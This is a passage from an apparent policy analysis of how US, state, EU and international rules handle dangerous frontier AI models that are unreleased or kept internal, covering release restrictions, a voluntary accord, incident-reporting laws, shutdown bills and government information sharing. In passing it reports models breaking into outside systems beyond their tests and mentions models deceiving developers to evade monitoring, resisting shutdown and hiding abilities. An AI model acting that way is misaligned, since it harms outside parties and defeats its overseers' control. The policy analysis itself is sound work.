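- How easily can others learn of it?

Anthropic says the bypass in the Amazon report would score very low on the first. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scheme. It would give officials a public standard, which they could either apply or explain why they had departed from it.

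### GPT-5.6, approved customer by customer

In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

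The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* reported that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He said OpenAI had told officials that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Much of this account comes from his message to staff and from unnamed sources, since neither OpenAI nor the government published the terms. The government later approved the wider release.

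Unnamed sources told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. They said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI had no stated legal duty to agree to the request. It had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable 5 directive, so it may have been willing to do much of this anyway. But the request came about two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a rival's models off the market with one letter, so OpenAI could not treat it as an ordinary request. During the preview, OpenAI also needed the government's approval for each customer, which is hard to distinguish from the preclearance that the June order had disclaimed.

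The arrangement also differed from the order's design, under which the developer and the government choose trusted partners together. Altman said the government approved the partners for GPT-5.6. Officials were still writing the framework at the time, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hoped it would make reviews more consistent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*.

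### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after several developers admitted that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page accord at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

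The companies promised four layers of controls, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quoted. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

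Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the promises into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

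The accord may still be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic already paid outside testers or gave them access, but they could end those arrangements at any time. Doing so will be more embarrassing for a company that has signed a public promise, and the duty to report to a board committee means unwelcome findings can reach the committee even if managers might prefer to ignore them. However, the accord does not require the auditors to publish anything or the company to stop when they find a fault.

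Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The force's announced tasks are to keep America in the lead and to consult industry, consumers, religious organisations and others. These tasks do not include testing models or approving releases, though a group with these members could easily influence both.

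### Models that nobody plans to release

A developer can use a dangerous model internally for months, or indefinitely, without offering it to customers. Some of the government's powers and agreements cover such a model much more fully than others.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it reach a model kept for internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | No | Yes, if the developer offers the model for testing |
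| The June order's framework | No | Partly: a developer may ask about a model in development, but the access period depends on a planned release |
| Export-control directive | Yes | Probably, if foreign nationals have access |
| Request to stagger a release, as with GPT-5.6 | Not formally | No |
| September accord | "Morally" | Yes, but the company does the monitoring and picks the auditor |

The accord goes furthest on paper because its controls apply "during training and deployment". A company that kept its promise would have to watch for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking before deciding whether to release a model. That covers the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the accord sets no capability threshold, and it does not require a company that finds a dangerous ability to tell the government or stop training.

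Export controls are the only measure in the table with legal force, and the Fable 5 letter suggests that they could apply within a company. The letter restricted access by Anthropic's foreign employees, and that part of the rule does not depend on whether the model is on sale. The Commerce Department could in principle send such a letter about an unreleased model, though the government has not publicly tried this. It would disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but it would not stop the company's American staff from using the model or training a stronger one.

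These measures therefore mostly help the government manage dangerous capabilities that already exist. Officials can look at a model early, help choose its first users and delay wider access, but none of the measures was designed to stop a developer from creating a dangerous capability. They may even give a company a reason to keep its best model to itself, since it attracts less official attention that way and can still use the model for its own research.

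### Speed and secrets against discretion

The best argument for the government's informal approach is its speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after a release, and officials arranged the GPT-5.6 preview before the launch, when a delay does the most good. The government also knows things that companies do not, such as what foreign intelligence services are trying to steal and which critical systems are already under attack. A public hearing would be a poor place to discuss that information or flaws that nobody has fixed.

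Officials with so much freedom may use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Transformer described the Fable 5 decision as the result of a struggle for influence among Trump's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's technical findings seem to have counted for little. The administration was also in an open dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, so a political motive is hard to rule out. But OpenAI was not in a similar dispute, and officials restricted GPT-5.6 within weeks, reportedly because it had comparable abilities. This is evidence against a purely political explanation.

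Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. People who want stricter rules also have reason to object to arbitrariness, because developers cannot design safeguards to meet a standard they have not seen, and a government without written criteria can be too lenient as easily as too harsh. Without such criteria, outsiders would have struggled to tell if officials had approved Fable 5 for political reasons.

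Developers also have no clear way to appeal, since the June order sets out no procedure for disputing the covered label. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and when it announced their return, it promised the government expanded early access, a dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued earlier work, and some of it is probably good for safety. But a company whose main products have just been switched off is in a weak position to refuse, and a smaller developer might not have been able to offer the same terms.

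Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Bessent has proposed an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The new body would give AI companies a significant say in safety reviews, which would bring in expertise but also let them help set the rules for their own products.

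Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written before the June order, argued for a regulator with legal authority to test a model before wide release and to pause the release if the model crosses a threshold set in advance. A law creating this regulator would have given officials a proper basis for examining Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and the companies a standard to meet. The regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to release a model widely, so that training and testing could continue freely. It would therefore have had no authority over the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were still in testing.

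## Laws that apply to unreleased models

Most AI laws apply once a company offers a product to customers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that apply earlier, while a model is still in training or while only its developer's staff use it. These laws mostly require developers to write down what they do about risk and to report some of that information. None of them lets an official halt a training run, though three bills in Congress would go further.

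### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the framework must explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and governs the internal use of its models. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it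 sets another reasonable schedule.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, which previously carried no legal penalty. But companies still choose their own thresholds, and they can change a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it. Enforcement may encourage companies to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

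New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a model doesn't have to be on sale to be covered. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The two laws still have different deadlines for reporting a serious incident, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

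Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is a requirement, starting a year later, that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

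Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its methods work. Audits improve on self-reporting, but the auditor only checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. Anthropic's February 2026 framework, for example, had no cyber threshold for an auditor to check.

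Employees may be the only people who know that an unreleased model is dangerous, so whistleblower protection matters more for these models than for products on sale. In California, covered employees can sue an employer that retaliates against them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and give directors a summary every quarter. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

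### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming but not what it can do.

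Article 55 requires the developers of such models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 sets out steps that companies can follow to show that they meet these duties. Companies that sign it assess risks throughout development, with lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. They send the Commission's AI Office a full report on a model by the time they put it on the market.

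The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. It can now inspect models due for release in the EU, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to the news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. These powers are stronger than those of any of the three states, but they concern the sale of a model, and the Commission cannot use them to halt training.

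It is unclear how far the EU AI Act covers a model that only staff use. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law) also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

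The duties during development most likely apply to models intended for the European market, and most of them do not apply to a model that a company permanently keeps internal. There could be an exception for an internal model that helps run a service sold in Europe. This will remain uncertain until the Commission or a court decides a case.

### One model under four laws

Suppose that in March 2028, when all the duties described above have begun, tests on a partly trained model show that it has crossed the threshold its developer set for cyber capabilities. The developer is large, operates in all three states and planned from the start to use more than 10²⁶ operations. It finishes training and lets only its staff use the model.

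None of the four laws requires the developer to tell anyone when a model crosses the threshold.

| Law | What the developer must report | To whom and by when | Can anyone order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | No, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York | A similar summary | Office in the Department of Financial Services, on a similar schedule | No, but the state can seek fines |
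| Illinois | A similar summary, and the results of the yearly audit | Emergency Management Agency, which shares the audit with the attorney general | No, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| EU | That the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, if the developer means to sell it there | European Commission, within two weeks of knowing | Only of sales in the EU |

A quarterly summary could reach California after people outside the company already have access to the model. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it, and OpenAI released Astra four weeks after the test result that led to the slowdown.

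The summary is also only as informative as the company's assessment, and a company that judges the catastrophic risk to be low can report that. A company that fails to put in place the safeguards its own framework requires breaks California law, but the attorney general would have to find out and bring a case, and staff could keep using the model in the meantime.

Officials would learn more quickly if something went wrong. Suppose the model breaks into another company's systems while working for the developer's staff. If this counts as a critical safety incident, the developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. In Illinois, it must tell both the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The EU's Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Code covers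 the model.

At least in California, many break-ins would not count as critical safety incidents. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it need not report a similar incident.

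### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. It would bring most of the states' approach into federal law. Large developers would have to publish frameworks, undergo yearly audits and send the Commerce Department quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including any loss of control or theft of weights, even if nobody was hurt, so they would find it much harder to leave a break-in like the one at Hugging Face out of their reports.

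The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. This is a harder question than the one Illinois auditors must answer, since a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still fail the IVO's review. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill does not specify how an IVO should weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a disaster, though the Commerce Department would have to approve each IVO's methods.

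An IVO would report at least every six months. If a model's new abilities made an earlier favourable judgment invalid, the IVO would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. No state official has such a power. The procedure would be:

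1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
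4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Anyone who violates an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

The power is broader than the usual meaning of "imminent", because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A secretary could therefore argue that a serious existing risk justifies an order, even if no disaster is about to happen. On that reading, an order could cover the model in the example, especially if its safeguards were weak.

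The bill defines a frontier model by the computing power already used to train it, so a developer could argue that a run still below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is not covered. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may build dangerous models below the threshold, which the bill would not cover.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use an export-control letter for that purpose, but they might still use one for a different stated reason. The letter about Fable 5, for example, cited foreign intelligence services.

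Most of the opposition concerns the states, which the bill would bar from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. Charlie Bullock made a similar objection to an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws would make it harmful overall.

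At a conference in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for a single national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected to a proposal to bar state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers's argument about small firms is weak for these laws, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. All three states acted before Congress did, which gives Fiefia's objection some support.

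Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outline would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, work that often happens before any release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

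In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought that several AI bills could reach the House floor as a package in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their majorities make a hearing more likely but are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto.

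### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

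A covered incident can be unintended harmful conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It can also be a loss of control, or a model resisting shutdown or concealing what it is doing, even if no damage results. The department could act before a disaster, but not on a test result alone, so Astra's Critical rating would not have been enough.

The bill may not apply to internal models. It covers a company that makes the technology available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that only staff use has no customers and earns nothing directly. The bill might still cover a company because of its other products, but the text does not clearly extend the department's power to a model the company has never offered to anyone. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within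 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu told CNBC that Congress should pass it this year because models were already hacking other companies without permission. Yet the Hugging Face break-in began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill exempted it. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. A clause ending the exemption once a model affects an outside system would remove this doubt.

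A shutdown order under the bill would not eliminate the dangerous capability, because the company would have to preserve the model's weights. Investigators could use the weights to find out what went wrong, but a thief could also steal them or the company could later run the model again.

### The ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, whether or not it is released. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

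Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced model and would need approval before releasing it. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would see a company's plans before training began, earlier than under any other law or bill discussed here.

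The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. This is meant to stop development once a model shows a precursory capability, a lesser ability that signals the model is approaching a dangerous one. The idea is sound, because a ban that applies only once superintelligence exists may come too late.

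But deception is a poor signal unless the final rules define it narrowly. Any competent language model can write a convincing lie on request, and researchers have already instructed Astra to hide its abilities in a test. Read literally, the ban could cover most models now on sale. Casar presumably intends something narrower, since he said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs.

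Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress at the time. In the next Congress, it would still have to get past a president who sees AI as a race that America must win.

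### Reporting duties or a power to stop

Reporting duties have the broadest support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that the large developers and safety advocates already backed disclosure and outside audits. These duties cost a large company little and don't require it to change its plans. They also let officials learn what normal development looks like, which they would need to know to recognise an emergency.

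Under the state laws, an official who reads an alarming report can do little more than ask questions. Casar argues that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. In the worked example, California could receive an honest report that a developer could not control its model, but the state would have no power under SB 53 to turn the model off. It would have to persuade the company or get help from the federal government, which has no clear power over such a model either.

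Officials with the power to stop a model need a way to know when to use it. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Both can hire specialists, but neither was set up to examine frontier models. CAISI, a federal centre, has more expertise but is small. An official without good evidence may stop a harmless model, as the government perhaps did with Fable 5, or accept a developer's assurances about a dangerous one.

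The FRONTIER Act tries to solve this by having private verifiers supply the evidence. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and send their reports to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. But the company would choose and pay its verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. It would therefore rely heavily on the threat that a verifier could lose its licence for missing the danger.

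The secretary could also act on little evidence. Before making the finding needed for a final order, the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department had published. The department could avoid this requirement by publishing no methods, which gives it a poor incentive. A provisional order would not need a technical assessment, yet it could keep a model switched off for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted. A developer ordinarily could not challenge it in court until a final order followed. The secretary would have to inform Congress of it within three days but would not have to publish it.

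A quick order is worth some risk of error when a model might cause mass casualties, and the 45-day limit and the hearing make this power less arbitrary than the one the government used in June. The bill's timetable is harder to defend. The emergency power would begin as soon as the bill became law, but the department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire one. For about 18 months, or longer if licensing was slow, the secretary could stop a model but might have to rely mainly on CAISI and on what the developer chose to disclose.

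## What governments tell each other about unreleased models

Under American and European law, a developer reports to its regulators. A model that can attack software used worldwide also matters to governments with no authority over its developer, but they depend on what the developer or its home government chooses to tell them. The closest thing to an international rule is a voluntary promise that sixteen companies made in 2024.

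### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories included most of the main American developers, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. In the text, which the AI policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess their models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

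Under the seventh commitment, companies should share information too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Anthropic would tell the US government and Zhipu would tell the Chinese government. A company may also count a foreign institute as a trusted actor, but the commitments do not ask any government to pass on what it learns. They also do not specify which results a company should share, or when. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that question for the period before a model is finished.

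The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one by late 2025, including ten of the sixteen original signatories. The six not listed are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, which was the only Chinese company among the sixteen.

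It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept their promise to inform governments, because such reports are confidential. Four developers had made an earlier promise at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had not yet given the UK institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

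The companies' own rules leave them a lot of discretion over what they tell governments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Google DeepMind only aims to tell governments about unmitigated risks, and only where sharing would help make frontier AI safer. The company judges these conditions itself and need not tell anyone if it thinks its safeguards are adequate. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, found that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's ASL-2 safeguards, while OpenAI's framework at the time contained no promise to notify a government.

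Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research also found that companies usually disclosed dangerous capabilities only at release or afterwards. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, nearly three months after the model's release.

Developers have gone further than governments in informing one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's member companies signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A developer's competitors may therefore hear about a dangerous capability before foreign governments do.

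### Who learned about Mythos Preview, and when

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and at the start of June it was still the only body outside the United States known to have had access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

Other governments had to work from the public announcement. Philenews' *AI Mythos* reported that finance ministers and central bankers discussed the model at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Washington that month, where Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called for close attention and strong safeguards. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20 countries, then asked Anthropic to brief leading finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses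 the model had found in the financial system's defences. The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws* reported in May that the company would do so.

A briefing of this kind is more useful than a general alarm because a supervisor who knows where the weaknesses are can press banks to fix them. But a briefing does not let a central bank test its own systems. Foreign governments had to wait for access to the model, and so did the US Federal Reserve. The Fed had joined the Treasury in April to warn the heads of the largest American banks about the model, yet it went at least three months without access, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

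The European Union waited longer for access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The negotiations covered, among other things, how much access Anthropic might gain to European systems while the agency used the model. On 12 June, a US export-control directive restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some of the roughly 200 organisations that already had Mythos Preview kept it, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, but ENISA was left out.

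On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). This was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months after it put the safeguarded version, Fable 5, on general sale. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. The British institute, which had early access to the first model, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source.

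At a private meeting in Singapore in April, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos and was refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, says that the request alarmed White House officials and that US officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

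Anthropic had good reason to refuse, since anyone with the model could use it to attack as well as defend. Sharing a list of unrepaired flaws would have been nearly as dangerous. China still had some protection, because Chinese users of the affected software could install patches once its makers published them.

Anthropic could not decide all this alone. In the spring the White House asked it to hold off on distributing the model more widely, and the June directive overrode its plans for foreign partners. A company that wants to warn or equip a foreign government may therefore need its own government's consent, and an ally cannot count on getting help in time.

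### What the safety institutes can pass on

The most obvious channel between governments is the network of national AI safety institutes, public bodies staffed by technical experts who test models. Its members first met in November 2024 and include the institutes of the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore, as well as the EU's AI Office. China has organisations that do similar work but did not join.

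The members agreed to share research, testing tools, ways of interpreting tests and the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate", so they can pass on a warning but don't have to. They also differ greatly in what they know, because an institute in the same country as a frontier developer can usually see that developer's models earlier, and most of the others have no such developer in their countries.

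In at least one clear case, an institute has passed on its results. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two, as Pistillo and Stix recount. Anthropic is based in the United States, so the American government already had the best chance of getting them. A warning would do more good if it went from the developer's home government to a country whose officials had never seen the model.

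Most of the institutes cannot punish companies, which makes companies more willing to talk to them. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it also enforces the AI Act. A developer might hesitate to send it an alarming result that could later support a fine. Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the office's testers from its enforcers, or protecting companies that report in good faith. The EU already offers similar protection in cartel cases, where the first company to come forward with enough evidence can avoid a fine entirely.

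The network also depends on CAISI, the American institute, because most of the leading developers are American. CAISI can still share results privately, but it stopped publishing assessments in June, so foreign institutes have had no new public ones to learn from.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said the first dialogue would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

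The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents strayed into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents did into government websites, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick call could explain what had happened. But the two sides had not publicly defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a break-in carried out with AI, and who would answer the call on each side. A dangerous result in a laboratory test would probably not count as an incident in the ordinary sense, because nothing has gone wrong outside the laboratory.

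The dialogue comes closer to covering unreleased models. Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared methods could help each side recognise a dangerous capability in its own models, but neither side would learn from them what the other had found.

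The meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 produced little more. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In its account, the Chinese government also promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

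China's public position is thus the more favourable to coordination. Beijing gives up little by taking it while American companies have the strongest models, because China would receive most of the warnings. Its willingness to give warnings is largely untested. Chinese developers such as Moonshot often publish their models' weights, which lets other governments examine the models after release but gives them no time to prepare.

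Suspicion of motives is another obstacle. When news of the planned talks emerged in July, Chinese state media and commentators called them a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026). If Beijing sees an invitation to talk as weakness, it may also dismiss an American warning about a dangerous model as a boast or a trick.

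The United Nations General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel was designed to assess existing research, not to receive confidential alerts about a particular model.

### The case against warning anyone

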